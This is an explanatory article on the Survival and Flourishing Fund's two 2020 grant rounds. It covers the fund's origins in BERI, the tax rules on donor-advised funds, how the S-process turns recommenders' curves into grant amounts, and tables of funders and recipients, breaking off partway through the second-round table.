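# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's two grant rounds of 2020

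## What was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and what had it done before 2020?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is an American philanthropic organisation that helps a small number of wealthy donors choose which groups to support. It focuses on the long-term survival of humanity, and many of its grants go to people who study the safety of artificial intelligence or other existential risks, meaning dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. SFF calls itself a "virtual fund" because it gathers applications and organises their evaluation, and donors then decide where their money goes. It expected its main round of 2026 to result in about $64 million in grants. In 2020 it was barely a year old, and the two rounds it ran that year led to published grants of about $5.4 million, part of which came from SFF's own account.

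Two individuals supplied most of the rest. Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who helped build the file-sharing program Kazaa and the telephone service Skype. He was later an early investor in the AI company DeepMind, and he co-founded two institutions that work on existential risk, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts. Jed McCaleb is an American programmer who created the bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox and co-founded the cryptocurrency ventures Ripple and Stellar. He did not join SFF's rounds until 2020, but before his SFF grants he had already given cryptocurrency worth $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that works on making advanced AI safe.

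SFF uses "funder" to mean a donor whose money is allocated in a round. A recommender evaluates the applications and states how valuable it would be to give each applicant money. SFF organised the rounds and, because of how it began, was also a funder in them in 2019 and 2020.

### From BERI to SFF

SFF grew out of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a public charity that gives free services and support to university groups working on existential risk. Andrew Critch founded BERI in 2017, according to *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, an entry on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Critch, a mathematician, had been a trader at Jane Street and a research fellow at MIRI, and had co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches methods of clear thinking. He later did research at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible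 AI.

BERI, which was set up to assist academics, soon began making grants as well. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, it announced a grants programme in September 2017, with $100,000 each for MIRI and the Future of Life Institute. In December Tallinn gave the programme about $5 million, and BERI became a channel for his support of the wider field. In January 2018 BERI granted CFAR $800,000 to help it buy a permanent venue, and shortly afterwards another $100,000 towards LessWrong 2.0, the rebuilt version of an online forum about rationality and AI.

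In August 2019 BERI announced that it planned to hand its part in Tallinn's grants to charities to "one or more other teams and/or processes that are separate from BERI". Griffes (2019) reposted the announcement on the EA Forum in *BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*. Critch, who had been central to those grants, would oversee the transfer and would probably continue advising Tallinn. BERI kept the grants to individuals made through its university collaborations, and had not decided whether to ask Tallinn to fund another open competition for individuals like its autumn 2018 one.

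The announcement named no successor, but one appeared within two weeks. *Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open until October 4th* (Habryka, 2019) introduced SFF as a new fund that was taking over "a significant chunk" of BERI's grantmaking. By January 2020, SFF had taken over most of that grantmaking. Its starting capital also came from BERI, whose programme for grants to organisations gave SFF about $2 million that BERI had received from Tallinn. So when SFF and Tallinn both appear as funders in 2019, both contributions originally came from Tallinn.

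The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) credits Critch with establishing the fund, with Tallinn's support, and with co-developing the S-process, its method for computing grant amounts from the recommenders' estimates and the funders' trust in each recommender. He was also a recommender. SFF had its own account and procedure, and some people have wrongly believed that BERI's board runs it. But Critch stayed on BERI's board while advising SFF, and Eric Rogstad, a software engineer and SFF's other adviser, also sat on that board for a time. SFF also sent money back to BERI, more than $1.6 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum entry.

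### Why only charities could apply

SFF keeps its money in a donor-advised fund (DAF) at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The IRS, the American tax authority, describes such a fund as a separately identified account that a charity, the "sponsoring organization", maintains and operates. Once the donor contributes money, the charity has legal control of it, but the donor may advise the charity on how to invest it and whom to give it to. Legally, therefore, SFF's advisers could only recommend a grant, and the community foundation made it. This is one reason SFF speaks of "recommendations" rather than awards.

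Some payments under this arrangement are taxed. Under the United States Code's *Subchapter G—Donor Advised Funds* (2023), the sponsoring charity owes a tax of 20 percent on any payment from a DAF to an individual. A manager who agrees to the payment knowing that it is taxable owes a further 5 percent, up to $10,000. On a grant of $50,000 to an independent researcher, the charity would owe $10,000 and the manager $2,500. The same taxes apply to a payment to an organisation if its purpose is not charitable, or if the sponsoring charity does not take formal responsibility for how the recipient spends it. Payments to ordinary public charities are exempt.

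SFF's eligibility rule fits that law closely. Habryka told applicants in September 2019 that SFF could make grants only to charities and not to individuals, so applicants had to belong to a charity, found one, or persuade one to sponsor them. He did not cite the statute. According to a reply in the comments under *Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open until October 4th*, sending money to individuals is much more complicated, both logistically and legally. Another reader asked there whether academics could apply, since universities are charities too. One reply put the chance that they could at 80 percent, and another reported that Critch had been asked and thought it seemed fine. SFF could fund people with a university affiliation, according to a reminder posted shortly before the deadline.

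Everyone else could qualify through fiscal sponsorship. As Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) explains, a registered charity accepts and manages money for a project that has no tax-exempt status of its own. The sponsor may also do the project's bookkeeping, payroll and tax filings, and must make sure the project spends the money within the rules for charities.

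This is why SFF's lists have one column for the organisation and another for the receiving charity, the body that legally accepts the grant. The two are often the same, but AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, received its grants through MIRI, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small think tank, received its grants through a charity called Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs. Individuals could also be funded this way. In late 2019 Tallinn supported the writer Jason Crawford with $20,000 through the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. Adding up the grants by receiving charity therefore gives a misleading picture of who had the use of the money. CFAR was the receiving charity for $370,000 in the third quarter of 2019, but $260,000 of that was for LessWrong.

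The tax on DAF payments applied only to the money in SFF's account. SFF listed Tallinn as an independent funder, and he may have had other options. But each of his grants in the 2019 round is listed with a receiving charity, as one would expect when both funders drew on the same pool of applications.

### The grants of 2019

SFF's homepage lists six grants from its own account, labelled 2019-Q3 and totalling $880,000. The two largest went to 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice to people who want to do good ($280,000), and LessWrong 2.0 ($260,000). The Future of Life Institute received $130,000, CFAR $110,000, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute $60,000 and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk $40,000. More than half of the total, $500,000, went to LessWrong, the Future of Life Institute and CFAR, which had all received money from BERI's programme before.

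It is uncertain whether an S-process produced these six grants. The only evidence that it did is the heading of the homepage table, where SFF attributes the listed grants to "the S-Process and the Initiative Committee". The Initiative Committee uses a different procedure. In a February 2026 copy of the homepage, included in Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund*, SFF describes the committee as a small group of Tallinn, SFF's advisers and a few anonymous voters that makes grants without receiving applications. The heading covers every grant since 2019, so it doesn't show which procedure produced these six. SFF published an announcement with a list of recommenders for the following quarter, but no such document seems to exist for 2019-Q3. Habryka's public call for applications came out only three weeks before 2019-Q3 ended, and it was for the next round. Critch and a few others may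 well have tried an early version of the S-process on these grants, but it is just as possible that SFF's advisers simply chose them.

The 2019-Q4 round is much better documented. The plan was to give away between $1 million and $2 million. Three days before the 4 October deadline, few applications had arrived, and the organisers encouraged more people to apply. Six recommenders took part. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) names the five who agreed to be identified: Alex Flint, Alex Zhu, Andrew Critch, Eric Rogstad and Oliver Habryka. The recommenders advised two funders, SFF and Tallinn, and the announcement lists 29 grants to 20 recipients. SFF's share was $920,000 and Tallinn's was $1.09 million, for a total of $2.01 million, slightly above the planned range.

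| Recipient | From SFF | From Tallinn | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longevity Research Institute | $160,000 | $140,000 | $300,000 |
| Ought | $100,000 | $150,000 | $250,000 |
| Center for Applied Rationality | $150,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Median Group | $50,000 | $120,000 | $170,000 |
| Topos Institute | none | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters | $10,000 | $130,000 | $140,000 |
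| 80,000 Hours | $40,000 | $70,000 | $110,000 |

The largest recipient, the Longevity Research Institute, worked on ageing rather than AI safety. Ought, in second place, studied how machine learning could support human reasoning. Smaller grants included $100,000 for a meditation project called Optimizing Awakening and Kindness, $60,000 for the Charter Cities Institute and $30,000 for the Earth Law Center. This mixture is roughly what one should expect from the selection method. By SFF's own account, the method generally favours a grant that at least one recommender is excited about over one that all of them find acceptable, so the list should not be read as the shared priorities of six people.

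The two funders received the same advice but divided their money differently. Tallinn gave thirteen times as much as SFF to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which plans food supplies for the aftermath of a global catastrophe, while SFF gave CFAR three times as much as he did. Each funder could give more weight to some recommenders than to others, and could adjust the amounts at the end. SFF did not publish the weights or say who set them on its behalf. Critch, one of the six recommenders, had co-founded CFAR, the third-largest recipient. The announcement contains no rule about when a recommender should stand aside.

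The $2.01 million figure is a sum of recommendations, and the two funders may have paid out more or less than that as a result of the round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) warned that some grants might fall through for practical reasons and that others might be added later. Any recommender could also veto the round's public endorsement of a grant. A funder could still fund a vetoed grant, but SFF would not list it among its "endorsed recommendations", the grants it publishes for a round.

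Totals for 2019 differ because SFF's homepage lists only its own 14 grants from the 2019-Q4 round and omits Tallinn's 15, which appear in the round's announcement. The homepage rows for 2019 add up to $1.8 million, or $2.89 million with Tallinn's grants included. In the copy of the homepage that Longterm Wiki preserves, SFF gives a rounded total of $2 million for 2019. This is closer to $1.8 million, which suggests that SFF left Tallinn's grants out of that total too.

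The gap affects any comparison between 2019 and 2020, because SFF's homepage table included Tallinn's grants only for 2020. In that table, SFF's grantmaking tripled between the two years, but it nearly doubled when Tallinn's missing $1.09 million is added to the 2019 total.

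## How did the S-process turn opinions into grant amounts?

The S-process lets donors spend money on the advice of several people, even if those people disagree. The "S" stands for "simulation" because the program that calculates the grants can also show what would change if a funder trusted someone more or put in another million dollars.

### From curves to dollars

A recommender starts by drawing a marginal value function for each applicant, a curve showing the value of one more dollar to the organisation, depending on how much it has already received. The curve normally slopes downwards because the first $50,000 may keep a small group open, while the tenth $50,000 pays for things it could manage without.

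The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) described these curves in words but gave no formula. In late 2021, recommenders set three numbers for each applicant: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how much the line between those two points should bend. Recommenders probably entered something similar in the 2020 spreadsheet.

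The recommenders then discussed the applications and revised their curves. The funders drew their own curves, which showed how much they valued letting a particular recommender direct one more dollar. A funder who trusted a recommender to pick a few excellent projects, but not to fill a long list, could draw a curve that started high and fell quickly.

People who took part in later rounds describe the calculation as a long series of $1,000 payments. The funder's next $1,000 goes to the recommender who is currently highest on the funder's curves, and that recommender passes it to the applicant that is highest on theirs. The recommender then moves one step down the funder's curve. The applicant moves one step down every recommender's curve, because it now has $1,000 more. The program repeats this until the money runs out.

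Finally, the funders could adjust the amounts. Habryka, who helped build the S-process, explained the value of this step in a 2026 conversation with software incubator founder Austin Chen. Speaking about the system in general, he said funders can see which grants another million dollars would produce before they commit it, and can withdraw if the recommenders' reasoning disappoints them. For 2020, SFF mentioned only "some final adjustments" and did not say how large they were.

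SFF described the method slightly differently for its 2019-Q4 round, writing of "marginal utility functions" and of "weights" that funders gave to recommenders. In the 2020 text, recommenders have "marginal value functions", funders have value functions for "deferring to each Recommender", and both groups adjust them during the round. The calculation was probably the same, since even in 2019 the weights came from functions that the funders specified. The later wording is clearer because a weight sounds like a fixed share of the money, whereas a function allows a funder's trust in a recommender to fall as that recommender directs more money.

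### A worked example

This example is invented and much simpler than a real round. One funder has $240,000 and two recommenders, A and B. Three organisations, X, Y and Z, have applied. Amounts are in thousands of dollars, and every curve is a straight line.

The funder values the next thousand through A at 5 − 0.02a and the next thousand through B at 3.8 − 0.02b, where a and b are the amounts A and B have already directed. At first A directs all the money. Once A has directed 60, the funder values the next thousand through either recommender at 3.8, so the two split the remaining 180 equally. A therefore directs 150 in total and B directs 90.

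A values X at 10 − 0.05x and Y at 5 − 0.025y, and sees no value in Z. A funds only X until X has 100, when A values both X and Y at 5. A then divides the last 50 between them, giving two thirds to Y because Y's curve is half as steep as X's.

B values another thousand for Y at 2 − 0.01y and another thousand for Z at 8 − 0.05z, and sees no value in funding X. Even after Z has received all of B's 90 thousand, another thousand for Z is worth 3.5 to B, while another thousand for Y is never worth more than 2. B therefore gives Y nothing.

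If the funder instead averaged the two recommenders' curves for each applicant, the results would be 5 − 0.025x for X, 3.5 − 0.0175y for Y and 4 − 0.025z for Z. The same $240,000 would run out when another $1,000 was worth about 2.33 at all three.

| Applicant | A's curve | B's curve | S-process grant | Grant from averaged curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 − 0.05x | 0 | 116.7 | 106.7 |
| Y | 5 − 0.025y | 2 − 0.01y | 33.3 | 66.7 |
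| Z | 0 | 8 − 0.05z | 90.0 | 66.7 |

Y is the only applicant that both recommenders find acceptable, but neither ranks it first. Averaging doubles Y's grant and reduces the grants to X and Z, which each have one enthusiastic supporter. Giving A more weight than B, in proportion to the 150 and 90 they directed, would increase Y's grant further, to about 79.

Averaging also mixes numbers from different people's private scales. If B multiplied every value by ten, B's preferences and the S-process grants would stay the same, but the averaged curves would now give X nothing, Y 104 and Z 136.

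The recommenders cannot know in advance how much money they will direct, so they need curves that cover a wide range of amounts. If the funder had let B direct more than 90, B would have continued funding Z until Z had about 127 before turning to Y. That switching point depends partly on A, whose grant of 33.3 has already lowered Y's value to B from 2 to 1.67.

### Vetoes, anonymity and conflicts of interest

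A's zero for Z could mean that A finds Z pointless or dangerous, and the calculation treats the two alike. In 2020 a worried recommender could try to persuade the others. As in 2019, the veto only kept a grant off the published list.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) said that any grant made from its own account despite a veto would appear on its homepage, but not as an S-process grant. SFF made no such promise for Tallinn or McCaleb, so if either of them went ahead with a vetoed grant, SFF's website may not show it.

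SFF kept the veto for the next round, according to its *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who served as a recommender in the second half of 2021, recalled that his group unanimously gave it up. He would have felt obliged to veto one organisation, because people would have taken an unused veto as approval, and the group wanted the public list to be complete. SFF's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) omits the passage about vetoes. By 2025, SFF was using asterisks to mark grants that recommenders wished to disown publicly.

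Funders could talk to recommenders outside the process as much as they liked, so a published grant amount may reflect private conversations as well as the curves.

Recommenders could remain anonymous. They could also publish their own inputs if they protected applicants' privacy and the identity of any colleague who had asked for anonymity. SFF allowed this even where it might help someone work out another recommender's inputs, but discouraged deliberate attempts to work them out. An outsider cannot recalculate the 2020 grants, or tell which recommender was responsible for any of them, without everyone's curves and the funders' adjustments.

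The rules on conflicts of interest in 2020 are less certain. In late 2021, according to Mowshowitz, recommenders reviewed the list of applicants, declared their conflicts and voted on them. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the organisation but could not otherwise discuss it or fund it, though other recommenders could. Mowshowitz had to step aside for Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong. He believed this cost it a decent amount of money, but it still received $880,000 in that round.

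SFF mentioned no conflict rule in its announcement for the second half of 2020. That is weak evidence that none existed, because SFF also mentioned none in its announcement for late 2021, even though Mowshowitz and his colleagues were following one then. The rule may well have applied in 2020, but nothing SFF published about that round shows whether it did.

### Changes from 2021 to 2026

In 2021 SFF began to call the spreadsheet a "table" and the system an "app". Larger changes followed, some meant to speed up the process. Speculation grants let any of about 40 people with budgets from SFF approve money for an applicant before the main round ends. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* names Critch and Habryka as the designers of the scheme. If an applicant receives $50,000 early and the round later recommends $80,000, it gets only the remaining $30,000. If the round recommends less than $50,000,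 the applicant keeps the full $50,000.

The round's evaluation also changes the budget of the speculator, the person who approved the early grant. In SFF's example, a speculator with a budget of $200,000 approves a $50,000 grant, leaving $150,000. The later evaluation credits the grant with $99,000, which brings the speculator's budget to $249,000. Under the 2026 rules, SFF guarantees consideration in the main round only to applicants that have won a speculation grant.

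By 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had divided its recommenders into a Main Track and two smaller tracks devoted to fairness and freedom (*SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024). Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) introduced matching pledges, under which a funder adds money only if the recipient raises some elsewhere. Applicants who accepted this condition received a boost in the calculation.

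The 2025 round also had a Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated adviser that averages the human advisers' curves after giving each the same influence. This is the averaging method from the worked example, but here it produces only one adviser among many. Its recommendations could differ sharply from those of the people whose curves it averaged. FAR AI, an AI safety research group, got $676,000 of its $919,000 through the synthetic adviser. MIRI got $1.607 million, almost all of it from the three advisers in the Freedom Track, and nothing from the synthetic adviser.

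### Objections and replies

The most detailed criticism of the S-process comes from recommenders in the late 2021 and 2026 rounds, who had larger budgets and different software than the 2020 recommenders. Some of their criticism concerns the calculation itself, so it is also relevant to 2020.

Mowshowitz advised applicants who wanted more money to ask for a lot. By default the software drew a straight line from the value of the first dollar down to zero at the largest useful amount. Suppose two applicants have equally valuable first dollars, but one could use $1 million and the other $100,000. If the money runs out when another dollar is worth half as much as the first, they receive $500,000 and $50,000. Recommenders could bend the curve to correct for this, but Mowshowitz thought they did not correct for it fully. The problem was worse in late 2021 because money was so plentiful that any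 recommender given the whole budget would have returned a substantial part of it. An applicant needed to be better than nothing and have a believable plan for spending a large sum.

He also thought that applicants benefited from knowing the right people, because recommenders had little time to investigate and relied on existing impressions and the word of people they trusted. In his view, applicants with a familiar kind of project and a record of small, visible successes had an advantage over those attempting something ambitious that would probably fail. He proposed hiring assistants to examine every applicant before the recommenders started. These habits don't depend on the software, and the recommenders of 2020 could easily have had them too.

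He also objected that the most enthusiastic recommender can fund a project that everyone else considers harmful. He wanted recommenders to be able to enter negative values, for everyone to see. He suggested that the program first fund the organisations that most recommenders would support on their own, so that nobody would have to spend their own share on an obvious choice. But he acknowledged that discussion already had some effect, since several organisations that others considered harmful lost their early supporters and received nothing.

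A recommender worried about using up their share can game the process by giving a low value to an organisation they expect a colleague to fund, saving money for another favourite. Habryka told Chen that funders should look for such behaviour and send less money through anyone who engages in it, which is another reason for letting funders move last. Mowshowitz felt the temptation but believed that his colleagues had resisted it.

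Even honest recommenders can draw curves that misstate their views. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a recommender from the 2026 round described an experienced colleague whose curves assigned no value to funding any applicant beyond $1.7 million. The colleague changed some of the curves after the two talked. Another recommender replied that he might be that colleague and that the figure made more sense in context, though he endorsed the criticism as a whole. Discussion exposed this problem, but it cannot be expected to catch subtler errors. The first recommender suspected that matching pledges had caused many of those, because SFF explained how the pledges worked only at the end.

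The same recommender complained that the compulsory tasks alone took much longer than the 30 hours SFF had estimated, and that one of them was to look over some 150 to 200 applications in an hour. Staff at Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs SFF, replied that recommenders had to skim all of the roughly 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50, and that they could divide up the deeper investigations. The staff also corrected several smaller claims, but they confirmed that the software had damaged four of the recommender's notes and admitted that it was not always good enough. These faults are weak evidence about the 2020 rounds, because SFF was still using a spreadsheet then.

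Another complaint was that SFF has no institutional memory, because it assembles a new group of recommenders for each round and nobody follows an applicant from year to year. The staff called this an overstatement. Typically three to six of the six to twelve recommenders have served before, and the paid staff and speculators stay on between rounds. Habryka and Eric Rogstad, the two recommenders SFF named for the second half of 2020, had both taken part in 2019-Q4.

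In *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, the same critic compared the method with an ordinary foundation, which can act quickly, keep sensitive grants private and attach conditions to its money. One commenter added that a foundation can also decide that a project should exist and look for people to carry it out, which is hard for a recommender who serves for three months and then returns to another job. Habryka replied that foundation staff share a reputation and tend to present a united front to their donor, whereas recommenders with different outlooks criticise one another's judgements in front of the funder. The critic was not convinced that this would protect funders from being misled, since recommenders also compete to please them. But the critic blamed most of SFF's problems on poor execution and hoped that a new S-process Habryka was planning would do better.

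## Who paid, who advised and who received money in the first half of 2020?

On 28 January 2020 SFF opened the first round in which the S-process divided money from three funders. Applicants had just under six weeks to apply. In *Survival and Flourishing grant applications open until March 7th*, Habryka (2020) said that SFF planned to grant between $0.8 million and $1.5 million. As in the previous autumn, only charities could receive money. Habryka mentioned early plans for a separate round for individuals and projects, but had "nothing concrete yet".

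The round went over its budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* gives a total of $1.82 million. The 28 grants near the bottom of SFF's homepage table add up to the same figure. Summed by funder, they come to $920,000 from Tallinn, $650,000 from SFF and $250,000 from McCaleb.

### Where the money came from

Tallinn and SFF had been the only funders in late 2019. Tallinn's contribution fell from $1.09 million to $920,000, and SFF's from $920,000 to $650,000. McCaleb, the new funder, gave $250,000, which made up for a little over half of their combined drop.

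His arrival does not explain why the round went over budget, since Tallinn and SFF alone gave $1.57 million, more than the planned maximum. Perhaps the funders liked the applications more than they had expected. Later rounds also exceeded their estimates. In the first half of 2023, for example, SFF distributed $21 million after forecasting $10 million.

If SFF paid its 2019 grants in full, only about $200,000 of BERI's $2 million was left, so the other $450,000 of SFF's $650,000 must have come from a new contribution or investment gains. Tallinn is the most likely contributor because he had supplied the original $2 million, but SFF mentions only that first grant on its homepage.

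### The fourteen recipients

| Recipient | From SFF | From Tallinn | From McCaleb | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | $290,000 | $110,000 | $30,000 | $430,000 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $20,000 | $280,000 | $40,000 | $340,000 |
| Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute | $120,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| 80,000 Hours | $120,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $180,000 |
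| The Future Society | none | $130,000 | $30,000 | $160,000 |
| Future of Life Institute | $100,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 | $140,000 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | none | $90,000 | $50,000 | $140,000 |
| Leverage Research | none | $80,000 | none | $80,000 |
| AI Impacts | none | $40,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Milan Griffes | none | $30,000 | none | $30,000 |
| BERI/CSER Collaboration | none | $20,000 | none | $20,000 |
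| Metamorphic Group LLC | none | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Convergence Analysis | none | $10,000 | none | $10,000 |
| Future of Humanity Foundation | none | none | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| **Total** | **$650,000** | **$920,000** | **$250,000** | **$1,820,000** |

Every grant is a multiple of $10,000, so someone probably rounded the amounts that the program calculated. The funders may have done so when they made their final adjustments. An AI-generated abstract of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H1 S-process recommendations announcement* mentions such adjustments for this round too.

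The money was more concentrated than in late 2019, when the largest recipient got 15 percent of the total. LessWrong got 24 percent this time, and LessWrong and MIRI together got 42 percent.

Seven of the fourteen recipients had already received money in 2019, counting the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which benefited this time through a collaboration with BERI. Together they received $1.13 million, or 62 percent of the total. But of the seven largest recipients of late 2019, only 80,000 Hours received another grant. The Longevity Research Institute and Ought, the top two, got nothing, and CFAR appears only as the charity that accepted LessWrong's money. Outsiders cannot tell whether the recommenders turned down the missing organisations or they had not applied.

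SFF and Tallinn divided their money very differently between the two largest recipients. SFF gave LessWrong $290,000 and MIRI $20,000, while Tallinn gave LessWrong $110,000 and MIRI $280,000. Perhaps SFF put more trust in a recommender who favoured LessWrong, and Tallinn in one who favoured MIRI.

Alternatively, the two funders may have agreed on a total for each organisation and then divided the payments in whatever way was convenient. A charity has little reason to care which account its money came from. All five organisations that SFF supported also received money from Tallinn and McCaleb, which fits either explanation. The split is therefore poor evidence that Tallinn thought less of LessWrong than SFF did.

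McCaleb made ten grants, none above $50,000, and the largest went to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. MIRI, to which he had once given $500,000 in cryptocurrency, received $40,000. The only recipient he alone funded in this round was the Future of Humanity Foundation, which supported the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford.

### What the main recipients did

The team behind the discussion site LessWrong also ran the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers from several AI safety groups published their work and criticised one another's. In 2020 the team added topic tags and published a set of books of LessWrong essays.

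MIRI worked on the mathematical theory of agents (systems that pursue goals) and kept most of its results private. In December 2020 it announced that its main line of research since 2017 was not making enough progress and that it would change direction. It spent about $7.5 million that year, so the round paid for less than 5 percent of its work.

The grants mattered much more to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which spent about $300,000 in 2020 and received $140,000 from the round. The institute studied several kinds of catastrophe and advised people who wanted to start working on such risks. Its papers that year included one on the risk of violent conflict in planning a defence against asteroids and one on the medium-term effects of AI.

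The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a small non-profit led by Ozzie Gooen, developed software and methods for making forecasts and working with uncertain estimates. 80,000 Hours published career advice and a podcast and ran a job board that listed about 80 positions in AI safety research at the end of the year.

The Future Society was a think tank that worked with governments and international organisations on AI policy. The Future of Life Institute campaigned for limits on autonomous weapons and worked on AI and on nuclear and biological dangers. It gave its 2020 award to William Foege and Viktor Zhdanov for helping to eradicate smallpox.

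Among the smaller recipients, AI Impacts studied how often technologies had improved in sudden leaps, because a sudden leap in AI would leave little time to prepare. It found ten large leaps. Convergence Analysis wrote about strategy for reducing existential risk, including how spreading an idea can do harm.

### How much of it was for AI safety?

SFF described all 28 grants as "general support", so the recipients could decide how to spend the money. For example, nobody can trace LessWrong's $430,000 to its AI forum or its books. Any breakdown of the money by subject therefore has to classify the organisations.

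The table below counts an organisation under AI safety only if its main work in 2020 was to make AI safe or to shape AI policy. Groups that studied several threats to humanity have their own row, as do groups that mainly provided a forum, career advice or forecasting tools.

| Main work | From SFF | From Tallinn | From McCaleb | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy: MIRI, The Future Society, AI Impacts | $20,000 | $450,000 | $90,000 | $560,000 |
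| Several existential risks: Future of Life Institute, Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, BERI/CSER, Convergence Analysis, Future of Humanity Foundation | $100,000 | $150,000 | $70,000 | $320,000 |
| Community, careers and forecasting: LessWrong, 80,000 Hours, Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute | $530,000 | $200,000 | $80,000 | $810,000 |
| Other: Leverage Research, Griffes, Metamorphic Group | none | $120,000 | $10,000 | $130,000 |

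By this rule, AI safety received 31 percent of the money. Tallinn gave it 49 percent of his money, while SFF gave it only 3 percent of its money.

A looser rule would also count every organisation for which AI was one important subject among others. That adds the whole second row, LessWrong and 80,000 Hours, and brings the total to $1.49 million, or 82 percent. The two funders' shares are then almost equal, at 82 percent for SFF and 80 percent for Tallinn, but more of Tallinn's money went to organisations doing the research and policy work, and more of SFF's to the forums and services around them.

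### Less expected grants

Leverage Research received $80,000, all of it from Tallinn. It had spent most of the 2010s on psychology and ways of organising people, and in 2019 it turned to studying how sciences progress in their early stages. SFF recommended $46,000 in its 2026 round for a project called The Inside Story of Leverage Research 1.0.

Milan Griffes, who had reposted BERI's handover announcement on the EA Forum in 2019, received $30,000 from Tallinn to study for a master's degree in mental health. Johns Hopkins University was the receiving charity. The smallest of the unusual grants went to Metamorphic Group LLC. Tallinn and McCaleb each gave it $10,000 through the charity Children, Families, and Communities.

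None of this money came from SFF's own account. SFF's advisers may have been wary of grants to individuals because such payments from a donor-advised fund are taxed. But the tax may not be why SFF gave them nothing, since it also gave nothing to The Future Society, an ordinary charity that it could have funded without incurring the tax.

The support of one enthusiastic recommender, or of Tallinn himself, could have been enough to secure the grant for a degree in mental health, which may seem out of place in a round focused on humanity's survival.

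### The recommenders

The identities of the recommenders who advised the funders in this round are unconfirmed. SFF named some recommenders for the rounds immediately before and after, but membership changed between rounds, so those lists do not establish who served in this one.

The recommenders' identities matter most for the grants to LessWrong. Habryka led the team that ran the site, had been a recommender in the previous round and publicised this one. If he was also a recommender this time, the largest sum in the round went to a recommender's own project, and it is uncertain whether any rule required him to recuse himself from that decision.

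Tallinn had co-founded both the Future of Life Institute and CSER, but he gave the Institute only $30,000 and supported CSER with $20,000 through BERI. Critch sat on BERI's board while advising SFF, but that $20,000 came from Tallinn, not from the account Critch advised on.

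## Who paid, who advised and who received money in the second half of 2020, and what changed?

The second round of 2020 was about twice as large as the first. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2020) set a deadline of 5 September and estimated that the round would distribute between $2.5 million and $3 million in December. The published grants total $3.605 million, of which Tallinn gave $2.705 million, SFF $650,000 and McCaleb $250,000.

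### What applicants had to tell SFF

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF org funding application for 2020-h2* (2020) asked each organisation for a long document about its history and plans. Earlier applicants could update and reuse their previous document. Applicants also supplied an organisation chart, an anonymised list of salaries, and one to three sentences on how they would improve humanity's long-term prospects.

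Applicants then named a "base amount" that they were fairly confident they could use over at least a year. They could add a larger "ambitious" request, and they had to explain what would change if SFF gave them only part of the base amount. Recommenders could use these answers to draw their curves. According to the form, each reviewer of an application would give one to three numbers, which suggests that the curves of 2020 were about as simple as those of late 2021.

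SFF also asked applicants which donors had turned them down and why, and whether any earlier supporter had withdrawn. Applicants could let reviewers publish their scores and written evaluations, but SFF's announcement of the results contains neither.

As before, every applicant needed a charity that would accept the money. On the form, SFF suggested that individuals without one apply to SAF, short for Survival and Flourishing .org. The EA Forum entry *Survival and Flourishing* describes SFF and SAF as related entities. SAF probably came from the plans for individual grants that Habryka had mentioned in January.

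Six recommenders evaluated the applications, but only Oliver Habryka and Eric Rogstad agreed to let SFF name them. In late 2019, five of the six had agreed.

### The twenty-one recipients

The Survival and Flourishing Fund listed 29 grants, which the table below combines by recipient.

| Recipient | From SFF | From Tallinn | From McCaleb | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | none | $779,000 | none | $779,000 |
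| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | none | $543,000 | none | $543,000 |
| Future of Life Institute | $23,000 | $347,000 | none | $370,000 |
| Topos Institute | none | $151,000 | $144,000 | $295,000 |
| Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) | $212,000 | $19,000 | $23,000 | $254,000 |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Research Scholars Programme | $218,000 | $30,000 | none | $248,000 |
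| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) | none | $247,000 | none | $247,000 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | none | $209,000 | none | $209,000 |
| Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | none | $69,000 | $56,000 | $125,000 |
| Median Group | none | $98,000 | none | $98,000 |
| Modeling Cooperation | none | $74,000 | none | $74,000 |
| Center for Innovative Governance Research | $58,000 | none | none | $58,000 |
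| Rethink Priorities | none | $57,000 | none | $57,000 |
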